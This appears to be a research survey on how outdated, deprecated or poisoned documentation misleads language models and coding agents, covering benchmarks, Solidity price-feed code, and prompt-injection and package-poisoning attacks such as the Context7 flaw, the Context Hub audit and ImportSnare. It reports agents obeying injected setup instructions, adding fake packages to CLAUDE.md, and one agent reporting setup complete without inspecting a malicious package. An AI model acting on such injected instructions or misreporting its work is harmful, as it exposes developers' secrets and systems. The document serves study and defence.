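| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
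| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74/83) | 26% (12/46) | 11% (2/18) | 13% (2/15) |

GPT-5.5's medical result is the most worrying. One outdated sentence overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), even though it answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without documents. Its results outside medicine look much better but rest on few questions. Only the two small models were tested both with and without the instruction to obey, so it's unclear how much that instruction contributed to GPT-5.5's 89%.

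Software had the lowest rates for four of the five models, and the reason is unclear. The instruction also mattered less for software. With a neutral label and no instruction, Qwen2.5-7B still abandoned 29% of its correct software answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 16%. These rates are low only compared with those for medicine. An agent that abandoned one in six correct answers after reading an old manual, such as one that lists deprecated contract functions, would be too unreliable to trust with a wallet.

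Making models defer less to documents would also make retrieval less useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical document instead, no correct answer became wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of the 36 answers it had got wrong unaided. Models need this help most on recent changes. Without documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on 33 medical reversals that had been settled for years, but only 76% and 87%, respectively, on the recent ones.

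The study's comparison across subjects is limited to four open models from 2024, plus GPT-5.5 as a stress test, although it tested 12 models for unaided accuracy on medical questions. Each model got one short document and could not search for a newer version, which an agent could do. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 185 of 200, but on only 42 of 50 in platform policy.

### Why dates alone did little

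A model might follow an outdated document because it ignores the date, or because it has no information showing that the advice has expired. To distinguish these causes, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. They showed the model the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question. For example, if a guideline from 2015 applied until 2020, the old answer is right for a question dated 2018 but wrong for one dated 2023.

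They call the result the applicability gap:

G = R(1) − R(0)

Here R(1) is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the document is valid, and R(0) is the share after the document has expired. The score is 1 if the model always gives the old answer while the document is valid and never after it expires, and 0 if the model ignores the date, whether it always follows the document or never does.

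| Model | Dates only | End date given in a sentence | End date given in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only the dates, one large model made the required switch on 6 of the 50 questions and the other on 7. With a prompt that also stated when the advice expired, they made the switch on 47 to 50. The small models improved much less.

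The gap is so large because the two tasks are different. In the example, a model given only the dates 2015 and 2023 would have to recall that the guidance changed in 2020. The document's age doesn't show whether its advice is outdated, since plenty of old advice still holds. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare 2023 with 2020. A human reader couldn't work out the end date from the other two dates either, so the low scores reflect missing information at least as much as poor reasoning.

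Experiments on the models' internals fit this explanation. The researchers copied the large models' internal state for the question's date from one version of a prompt into the other. The preference for the old answer followed the copied state, shifting by 23.08 units of raw score in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Copying the state for the document's own date shifted the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03. Some of the network components responsible also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. These tests used about 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched answers on them.

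Asking a model whether a document seems outdated is a poor substitute for an end date. Llama-3.1-8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also rejected 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without the document, even though it had classified all of those documents as superseded.

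Newer models have trouble with versions too. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Each amendment to a customs rule identifies the rule it replaces and the date it takes effect, and the earlier version remains correct for its own period. The best average score was 68.5%. Accuracy reached 59.7% on questions that gave the date indirectly, such as "three years later", and only 26.7% when the prompt contained a misleading statement from the wrong version.

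These scores reflect more than version handling, because the documents mix Bangla and English, nearly all use two calendars, and a wrong date scored zero on most questions. Sobhani and colleagues also found that models often kept a confident answer from memory when the supplied official text contradicted it, which is the reverse of the failure in the stale-document study. Newer models may therefore make both kinds of error.

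### When old and new passages arrive together

In most of these tests, the model saw only the old document. A real search often returns the old and new versions together, and Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the *HoH* benchmark for that case. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write questions about the changes. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search database of 219,463 documents that includes the old versions of articles.

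They tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The table below compares two setups. In the first, the model received one current passage and two on the topic that didn't contain the answer. In the second, it received the same kinds of passages plus an outdated one. The remaining replies expressed uncertainty.

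| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% → 81% | 4% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% → 69% | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

Adding one outdated passage roughly quadrupled the rate of wrong answers, even though the context also contained the correct answer, but the models still answered most questions correctly. Adding irrelevant passages had little effect. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison with the medical results, but retrieving the current document evidently helps a great deal, even alongside an outdated one. Ouyang and colleagues also found that retrieving only the outdated passage was worse than retrieving neither version, because with neither, the models tended to respond that they didn't know.

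The effect of sorting the passages by date depended on the model. Ouyang and colleagues scored each reply 1 if correct, 0 if uncertain and −1 if wrong. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 79% with the newest passage first and 54% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first, averaging 48% compared with 5% for the newest first. An operator who chose an order that suited one model could make the system much worse by switching to another.

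Recognizing the old passage as outdated didn't reliably prevent wrong answers either. When Llama-3.1-70B did so but failed to recognize the other passage as current, 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 4% when it classified both correctly.

The benchmark's outdated passages are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they resemble the current ones more closely than old material on the web usually would. The models tested date from 2024 and have at most 70 billion parameters. Models could not act on their answers in either this study or the stale-document study, and neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

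### Ranking documents by date

Another approach is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. The usual method is recency re-ranking, in which the system reorders search results to favour newer documents. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses the score

score = 0.7 · cos(q, d) + 0.3 · 0.5^(age/14)

where cos(q, d) is the similarity between the question and the document, and age is in days. The bonus starts at 0.3, halves every two weeks and practically vanishes within a year. This suits news, but it can't separate last year's medical guideline from one that is ten years old, because both get a bonus of almost zero.

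Ahmed and colleagues used a rule with a longer memory:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the database to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier advice, and 0 otherwise. In a database that spans 40 years, a document two years newer than another would gain only 0.5 × 2/40 = 0.025, which a small difference in wording could cancel.

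For each question, the database held one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were correct, the rule reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in all four tested combinations of model and subject.

| Subject and model | Correct dates, before → after | No dates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
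| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

The gain was real but modest, and more than half the answers were still wrong. (The percentages match whole counts out of all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, so they probably include questions the model would have got wrong without any document.) Without dates, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. With incorrect dates, the rule never put the current document first in any subject, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

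A document can easily get the wrong date. Moving a wiki to new software may give every page the date of the move, and correcting a typo can make an obsolete page look new. An attacker can choose any date. A planted text in the style of CorruptRAG, which describes the correct answer as outdated, could receive both the recency bonus and the bonus for replacing earlier advice.

Favouring new documents can also lower ranking quality on facts that haven't changed. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about the latest state of a fact, with one current passage among 50 others. Of the passages wrongly ranked above the current one, 84% to 98% were outdated, although that share also depends on how many outdated passages were included. Among the methods tested that take time into account, one that adds a recency score raised a standard measure of ranking quality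 from 62 to 78 (out of 100) on changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on unchanging ones. Another, MRAG, also reached 78 on changing facts and lost only about two points on unchanging ones, so a careful design can avoid most of the loss.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their search engine. Penalizing older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current document in the top five from 87% to 70%.

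### Recording when advice applies

The results favour giving the model a validity interval over giving it a publication date, but somebody has to supply the interval.

*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a retrieval system that stores the periods during which facts are valid, and reports that most texts rarely state these periods. The system discards vague expressions such as "later", on the principle that a wrong date is worse than none. It treats a fact with no stated period as valid at all times. This keeps undated facts available, but it also means the system treats undated facts from an outdated wiki page as still valid.

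The system therefore relies mainly on contradictions. Its operator lists relations that can't both hold between the same two things, such as "friend of" and "enemy of", and when two statements conflict in this way, the later one replaces the earlier one. MemStrata, a commercial memory system for agents, similarly retires a stored value when a newer statement contradicts it. Yadav (2026) reports in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that ordinary retrieval gave the superseded value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, while MemStrata almost never did. Yadav works for the company that makes MemStrata, so these figures need an independent check.

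These rules work best for simple facts with one value at a time, such as a program's current version number. It's harder to detect that a new page on deployment procedures contradicts three paragraphs of an old one. A rule that always favors the newest statement also allows a planted entry to replace a true one, unless the system checks provenance, meaning where the entry came from and who could have changed it.

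Customs amendments avoid much of this problem because each one names the text it replaces and the date of the change. A company could require the same for updates to its wiki, and a DAO for proposals that supersede earlier ones. The author of a new procedure knows the day it replaces the old one and can add that date to the old page in a minute.

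## Deprecated smart-contract documentation

Developers mark a function as deprecated when they want people to stop using it, usually because they have written a better one. In most software, they eventually remove the old function, and programs that call it fail visibly. On a blockchain, the old function often keeps working, so an agent that follows outdated documentation may get no error.

### Why superseded contracts stay dangerous

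A company can switch off a web service after replacing it, but the creator of a smart contract usually can't remove its code from the blockchain. A new version gets a new address, and anyone can still call the old one at its original address. A company that calls a contract "unsupported" has stopped maintaining it, but the contract runs as before.

Some developers get around this with a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that passes each call to a second contract containing the logic. The owner can later point the proxy to a different contract. For example, applications that use Chainlink, a large provider of price feeds, call a proxy that reads the price from a contract called an aggregator. Chainlink replaces the aggregator from time to time.

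This keeps applications running, but documentation can become wrong even when the address it gives is still right. For example, aggregators have minimum and maximum price settings that most feeds no longer use. Chainlink now tells developers to set their own limits, so a developer who follows older instructions may rely on a safeguard that no longer works.

Old instructions also stay online. For example, an older copy of Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference*, hosted at a preview address, still appears in search results beside the current one. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, a 2025 paper on correcting models' outdated suggestions, cites a finding that developers eventually migrate only 22% of their uses of deprecated functions. Much of the public code that models learn from and agents retrieve therefore still contains the old calls.

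### The latestAnswer example

A Chainlink feed publishes a new price when the market has moved by more than a set percentage, or when a set time called the heartbeat has passed since the last update. Some heartbeats last several hours. A feed can also get stuck. Possible causes, according to the smart-contract auditor Ackee, include a faulty upgrade and the computers behind the feed failing to agree on a price.

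The older function for reading a feed, latestAnswer, returns only a price. The current version of Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* marks it "Deprecated - Do not use this function". Its replacement, latestRoundData, returns five values, including the price and updatedAt, the time of the last update.

Suppose a price feed freezes at $2,000 per ETH (ether) while the market falls to $1,200. A contract that lends up to 75% of the collateral's value receives 100 ETH. It values the collateral at $200,000 and lends $150,000, but the collateral is worth only $120,000. At the true price, the contract would have lent at most $90,000. The borrower can keep the loan and abandon the collateral, which leaves the lenders $30,000 short. Anyone else who notices the frozen price can do the same until the contract runs out of money.

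A contract written from an old tutorial might read the price in one line:

```solidity
int256 price = feed.latestAnswer();
```

A contract written with the current function can also check the price's age:

```solidity
(, int256 price, , uint256 updatedAt, ) = feed.latestRoundData();
require(price > 0, "no valid price");
require(block.timestamp - updatedAt <= MAX_AGE, "price too old");
```

Here block.timestamp is the current time on the blockchain, in seconds, and MAX_AGE is a limit that the developer chooses. For a feed with a one-hour heartbeat, the developer might choose 3,900 seconds, which leaves five minutes for delays. If the feed froze at 9:00 and the borrower applies at noon, the price is 10,800 seconds old. The last line fails, so the blockchain cancels the whole transaction and the contract lends nothing.

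A developer guards against stale prices by comparing the price's timestamp with the current time, whichever function supplies it. The old interface had a separate function for the timestamp, latestTimestamp, so a careful developer could have checked the price's age even then. Calling latestRoundData gives no protection if the developer ignores updatedAt, the timestamp it returns.

The check detects only old prices. A feed that froze 40 minutes ago would pass, and so would a manipulated price that arrived on time. Rejecting old prices can also stop the contract from selling the collateral of borrowers who can't repay, because it may need the same feed to do so. Chainlink advises pausing or switching to another mode of operation while investigating the delay.

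Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to write the lending contract, and the assistant retrieves the old tutorial. It copies the line with latestAnswer and writes code that multiplies the result by the amount of collateral. The contract compiles, and it probably passes its tests because developers usually test with a mock feed that returns whatever price they give it. Developers may not notice the missing check until a real feed stops updating.

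Limiting the assistant to official documentation wouldn't reliably solve this. Chainlink's *AggregatorInterface v0.2.1 API Reference*, which belongs to a local testing tool, lists latestAnswer without any warning. In its feeds overview, Chainlink suggests checking either latestTimestamp or updatedAt, although the main reference marks latestTimestamp as deprecated. An assistant that retrieved only one of these genuine pages would have no sign that it conflicts with the main reference.

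Human developers make this kind of mistake too. According to a report submitted to an audit competition run by Immunefi, a platform for reporting security flaws, the price adapter of the eBTC protocol used latestRound, another function on Chainlink's deprecated list. This function returns 0 instead of an error when the feed has no answer yet, according to a warning in the comments of the live Chainlink code.

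### A $5 million loss through an old contract

On 5 March 2025, an attacker stole more than $5 million through an outdated contract belonging to 1inch, a service that searches crypto exchanges for good prices. Independent firms called resolvers fill its users' orders. According to 1inch, resolvers already had to use Fusion v2, the second version of its order system, to trade with users. But the first version remained on the blockchain, and some resolvers' own contracts still accepted instructions from it.

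BlockSec's *#9 1inch Incident* (2026) explains the flaw. The old settlement contract built a message for the resolver partly from data the caller supplied. It mishandled the length of that data, which let the attacker insert forged settlement details. The resolver's contract checked only that the message came from the settlement contract, so it accepted the forgery.

ChainCatcher's *1inch hacker returns most of the funds after receiving the bounty* cites an analysis by the security firm Decurity, which identified the victim as TrustedVolumes, a trading firm. Decurity traced the flaw, which several audits had missed, to a November 2022 rewrite of the code. The attacker took about 2.4 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and 1,276 wrapped ETH, according to the security firm SlowMist, cited in CryptoSlate's *1inch hit by $5 million exploit in outdated smart contract*. Behnke (2025) reports in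 *Explained* that the attacker returned most of the money after negotiations, and 1inch says that its users lost nothing.

None of these accounts involves AI. Outdated documentation doesn't seem to have caused the theft, since 1inch says it advises its partners to upgrade whenever it releases a new version. The affected resolvers had left the old connection in place. The theft therefore shows that a superseded contract can lead to losses, but it isn't evidence that outdated documentation can mislead an agent. Still, an AI assistant that built a new resolver from a guide to Fusion v1 could recreate the same weakness.

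There appears to be no documented loss from an AI acting on deprecated contract documentation. Marino and Juels list agent mishaps, including an attack in which injected commands made the agent Aixbt send away $100,000 worth of ETH, but none that began with outdated documentation. Such a loss would be hard to recognise because investigators can examine the deployed code and the attacker's transactions, but neither shows what an assistant read when it wrote the code.

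### How often models use deprecated functions

The best measurements come from Python, a general-purpose programming language. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated. The tests behind that figure centred on 145 functions with known replacements, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model.

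A small test of a newer model suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Ever had Cursor confidently write a deprecated API?*, a post on a coding tool's forum, reports a test that gave Claude Opus 4.8 about 15 tasks for each of several libraries and checked whether the code compiled. The model scored 80 out of 100 on Prisma 7, a new major version of a database library, and still wrote setup code that Prisma had removed. The exact score means little with so few tasks.

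Liu and colleagues studied how to make models forget deprecated functions. They took three small open models with training data ending between February 2023 and February 2024, and had each model complete real pieces of code five times. Every model produced at least 76 of the 145 deprecated functions. Further training could suppress most of this behaviour, but functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove, which makes sense because that data showed them only as current. Even a model trained to forget latestAnswer can still copy it from a tutorial.

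For Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the available studies measure related problems but don't count deprecated calls separately.

- *SolContractEval* (2025) collected 985 compilation errors from contracts that models had written. Features specific to Solidity, including differences between compiler versions, caused 49.61% of them. That category also covers errors unrelated to versions, such as mistakes with data types.
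- Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan (2026), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts*, ran an automated checker on 1,033 contracts. It found at least one weakness in 47.4% of those by GPT-4.1, 53.2% by Gemini 2.5 and over 75% by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's contracts averaged 222 lines and GPT-4.1's only 33, which probably explains much of the difference.

So nobody seems to have measured how often a coding assistant would write latestAnswer today.

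### Whether current documentation helps

Current documentation helps a great deal, at least when the model gets the right page. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023, when the models' training data had already ended. In one condition, the model received a short note about the change, for example that numpy.histogram should replace scipy.histogram, which had been removed. In the other, it also received the full documentation.

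Of the 270 changes, 45 involved deprecated or removed functions. The table shows how many of the 45 programs for these changes used the replacement, and how many of those also ran.

| Model | Used the replacement, note only → with documentation | Also ran, note only → with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40 → 45 | 25 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31 → 41 | 21 → 36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 33 → 44 | 22 → 35 |
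| CodeLlama-34B | 40 → 44 | 16 → 29 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 7 → 40 | 1 → 26 |

Ashik and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, then check their own code for the deprecated function and for incorrect arguments. With these instructions, only 195 of the 2,970 programs did not reflect the change at all. About a sixth of those, or roughly 1% of all programs, used only the old function. Using the old function was therefore a minor cause of failure, and most of the remaining errors came from using the new function incorrectly. The models are old and mostly small, so current ones would probably do better.

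Retrieval gives a similar benefit in Solidity. In *Bridging Solidity Evolution Gaps*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 131 documented changes to the language that can break existing code. They generated 1,460 contracts that a newer compiler would reject and asked GPT-4o to repair them. It repaired 79.3% by itself and 95.2% with a tool that looks up the relevant change in the official documentation. With the lookup switched off, the tool repaired 80.8%, so retrieval accounted for nearly all of the gain. On 33 real contracts, the tool raised the number repaired from 24 to 32.

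These results depend on finding the right document. Ashik and colleagues gave the model that document, while Ye and colleagues searched a small collection containing only official changes and ranked the right one first just 81% of the time. A search of the open web could instead return an old tutorial or planted documentation. In the stale-document tests, a superseded document overturned between 11% and 35% of models' correct answers about software.

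Both studies also used tests that a contract calling latestAnswer can pass. Ye and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the contract compiled, and Ashik and colleagues counted a program as working if it ran. An assistant that keeps revising its code until the errors stop would therefore have no reason to remove the call.

A tool that checks code for known deprecated functions can fill part of this gap. Ackee's checker flags latestAnswer and suggests latestRoundData instead, whether the old call came from a tutorial or the model's memory. But an assistant could clear the warning by switching to latestRoundData without checking updatedAt, and the contract would still lend $150,000 against $120,000 of collateral. A developer can catch both mistakes with a test that gives the imitation feed a three-hour-old price and checks that the contract refuses the loan.

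## Poisoned documentation and code examples for coding agents

A coding assistant that reads current documentation is less likely to write deprecated functions, and several services now supply it automatically. Context7, run by the software company Upstash, is one of the most popular. In the company's launch post, *Introducing Context7*, Akar blames old training data for the broken code that assistants often write for recently updated libraries. Context7 fetches a library's current documentation and passes it to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol, but until February 2026 it could also pass on an attacker's instructions.

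### The Context7 flaw

Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library with Context7 and add "Custom Rules", which were meant to help AI assistants interpret the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 delivered these rules unfiltered. Researchers at the security firm Noma found the flaw. The rules arrived alongside genuine documentation, from a server the developer had chosen to trust, so an agent had no reliable way to tell that a stranger had written them.

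The researchers demonstrated a malicious entry whose rules instructed an assistant looking up the library to find files containing passwords and keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files under the pretext of cleaning up. This prompt injection would have worked even if the documentation itself were accurate. The attacker had to wait for a developer to ask about the malicious library, but Noma pointed out that attackers can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible.

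Noma told Upstash about the flaw on 18 February 2026, and on 23 February Upstash deployed a fix that sanitised the rules. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, published its record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), on 18 August, almost six months after the fix. The record lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, but NVD had not yet given its own score. VulnCheck, the security firm that supplied the record, rated the flaw 6.4 out of 10, or medium, in *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, although Infosecurity Magazine had called it critical.

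VulnCheck rates the direct impact on Context7, the vulnerable product, as none and the impact on connected systems as high. This makes sense because Context7 only looks things up. Anthropic's *Context7*, the page from which users add the service to Claude, lists two tools, one that finds a library and one that queries its documentation. Neither can delete a file. The agent did the damage with its own file and network access, so a developer who checked only Context7's permissions would have found nothing alarming.

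Upstash now checks submitted documentation for prompt injection in two stages, and Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes a classifier that also looks for malware patterns. These checks are a sensible response to the flaw Noma found, but like other filters for injected commands, they would probably miss a guide that simply recommends the wrong package.

### The Context Hub audit

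AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced a similar service, Context Hub, by asking whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer each other's questions. Contributors submit documentation, and maintainers decide whether to merge it. In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) tested what would happen if a maintainer merged a poisoned guide. Shmueli develops LAP, a competing tool that uses only official specifications, and so has an interest in showing that community documentation is dangerous. Shmueli discloses this and published the records of individual runs.

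The audit used two guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide told developers to install an extra package that didn't exist and told the agent to add it to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude reads whenever it works on the project. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub and uploaded nothing to the real one. Three Claude models each ran 10 times per guide at each of four effort levels, for 240 isolated runs.

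| Model and guide | Fake package in code and dependency list | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40/40 | 35/40 | 0/40 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40/40 | 36/40 | 0/40 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21/40 | 23/40 | 19/40 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14/40 | 23/40 | 19/40 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0/40 | 0/40 | 30/40 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0/40 | 15/40 | 9/40 |

Haiku, the smallest model, added the package every time and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package but still added it to the project in the same run, so a warning didn't mean that the project was safe. Opus never put the package in the code, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it listed the package in CLAUDE.md as something the project needs. That may be worse in the long run because developers usually share this file along with the rest of the project, so a colleague's assistant could read the entry months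 later and install the package.

Higher effort settings helped Sonnet, which added the package to the code in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. They didn't help Opus with CLAUDE.md. On Stripe, Opus wrote the false entry in 5 of 20 runs at the lower settings and 10 of 20 at the higher ones.

The setup favoured the attacker because the agent's instructions were to always consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation, which is roughly what the attack required. The audit also skipped the maintainers' review. Shmueli argues that this review is weak, since documentation changes were merging within hours while proposed security fixes sat unreviewed. But nobody tested whether these two guides would have passed it. The comparison between Plaid and Stripe is also loose, because the guides differed in structure as well.

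### Steering an assistant towards a package

A fake package is useful to an attacker because installing it can immediately run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. The attacker can plant the package's name first and upload the package once assistants start recommending it.

Shmueli's agents were told which guide to fetch. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, studied a harder case, in which a search has to retrieve the poisoned documentation and the attacker doesn't know the exact question. Their attack has two parts, which correspond to PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions. A short string of characters makes the document more similar to typical programming questions, and a code comment recommends the attacker's package as an improvement on the real one. They tuned the string on 80% of a collection of questions and tested the attack on the rest. They counted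 the attack as successful only if the assistant's code imported the attacker's package.

The attack's success varied widely by model and programming language. A package posing as a safe version of matplotlib, a Python charting library, appeared in 68% of GPT-4o-mini's answers but only 10% of GPT-4o's. For the five Rust libraries tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended the fake package 50% to 96% of the time. For JavaScript libraries, none of the six main target models did so more than 16% of the time. Names that suggested a safer or newer version generally worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. Even a package with "malware" in its name appeared in 20% to 53% of answers about seaborn, another charting library, but those figures seem to come from only about 15 questions per model.

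The attack started to work on matplotlib when poisoned documents made up 3% of the documents about the library, or 0.01% of the whole database. The 3% figure is more useful because, as with PoisonedRAG, the size of the whole database matters little. Success also depended on the retriever, so an attacker who guesses wrong about it may rarely succeed. For a fake version of the pandas library, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 36% with the retriever it was tuned on, and 30%, 15% and 1% with three others.

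Those models are now old. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) ran a more realistic test in July on current coding agents, which can install packages themselves. They altered only a project's setup files, then asked the agent to set up the project without hinting at security. The table shows how often the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. An untrusted source is an unofficial package server, which can supply a malicious package under a familiar name.

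| Coding tool and model | Look-alike package name | Untrusted source on the same machine | Untrusted source on the internet | Known-vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
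| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

Most agents were good at spotting bad names but not bad sources. The same model could also pass in one tool and fail in another. Bagmar and Saraf repeated the local-source test 30 times with Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI, and it caught the attack in 9 of those runs, compared with 10 of 10 in Claude Code. With the internet source, Sonnet 4.6 failed every time in Claude Code and passed every time in Copilot CLI. They attribute the first difference to Claude Code's pause for approval before it runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's built-in instructions. A company therefore can't judge its risk only by which model it uses.

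When Opus 4.8 caught the local source, it had downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that the package collected secrets. In a run that failed, Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that setup was complete.

The last column shows a failure that needs no attacker. A project's dependency list becomes outdated when a version it names is later found to have a security hole. Every agent installed such versions in every run. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the version. The models had the relevant information but didn't use it. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused one such version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. Prompts that told other models to check names and sources had no effect on whether they installed vulnerable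 versions.

Agents were much less likely to follow recommendations from other channels. In one test, an error message recommended installing an unrelated package, and every agent refused every time. Agents apparently treat a project's documentation as more authoritative than its error messages, though the same person could have written both.

### Vulnerable code as a retrieved example

An attacker may not need a malicious package if they can get the assistant to write insecure code itself. Assistants treat examples in documentation as models to copy. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack that hides malicious code in the examples that come with "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Bagmar and Saraf cite its finding that direct malicious instructions never worked against strong defences, while the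 same code hidden in documentation got through 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

Poisoned code doesn't have to look malicious. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 12,053 real functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The clean database held only repaired versions. For each programming request, they added the vulnerable functions most similar to it, then had a retriever pick one example for the model to work from. Another language model judged whether the resulting code was vulnerable.

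The table gives the share of code that was vulnerable with zero, one and nine poisoned examples. JINA compares meanings using vectors, while BM25 matches words.

| Model | JINA: none → one → nine | BM25: none → one → nine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 42% → 47% | 27% → 30% → 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% → 34% → 37% | 22% → 28% → 33% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% → 48% → 53% | 27% → 33% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% → 44% → 50% | 28% → 33% → 35% |

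One poisoned function among more than 12,000 raised the share of CodeLlama's code that was vulnerable from 29% to 48%. The 48% figure is the most quoted result, but it overstates the effect because it includes code that would have been vulnerable anyway. The increase of 19 percentage points is large, especially as JINA retrieved the poisoned function for only 38% of requests. When CodeLlama received it, roughly half the outputs seem to have changed from secure to vulnerable.

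Poisoning did more harm when retrieval was better. JINA ranked the most relevant function first 79% of the time and BM25 only 14%, so BM25 rarely showed the model the poisoned example or a useful one. Lin and colleagues suggest picking the second most similar example instead, but they didn't test this, and an attacker could respond by planting two poisoned examples.

Small differences in the table mean little. With BM25, two models' rates rose by 6 points, more than the poisoning can easily explain, since only about 5% of requests retrieved the poisoned function. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on only 72% to 84% of samples, depending on the language.

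The attack was far less efficient when the attacker didn't know what developers would request. Adding about 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to 20% of the database, raised CodeLlama's rate with JINA from 29% to only 36%.

### CodePoisonRAG's chosen weaknesses

Lin and colleagues used existing vulnerable code. In *CodePoisonRAG* (September 2026), Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko let the attacker choose both the task and the weakness. They started with a secure function, removed or replaced the step that made it safe, and wrote in a comment that the code handled the danger. For example, a function that lets users download log files should check that the requested file is in the log folder. Without the check, a user could download any file the program can read. They made 85 vulnerable functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten kinds of weakness, and added them to a database of 12,053 clean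 ones.

The retriever and reranker put the right poisoned function among the top three results for all 85 requests. An attack succeeded if the model's code then contained the chosen weakness.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79/85 (93%) | 60/85 (71%) |
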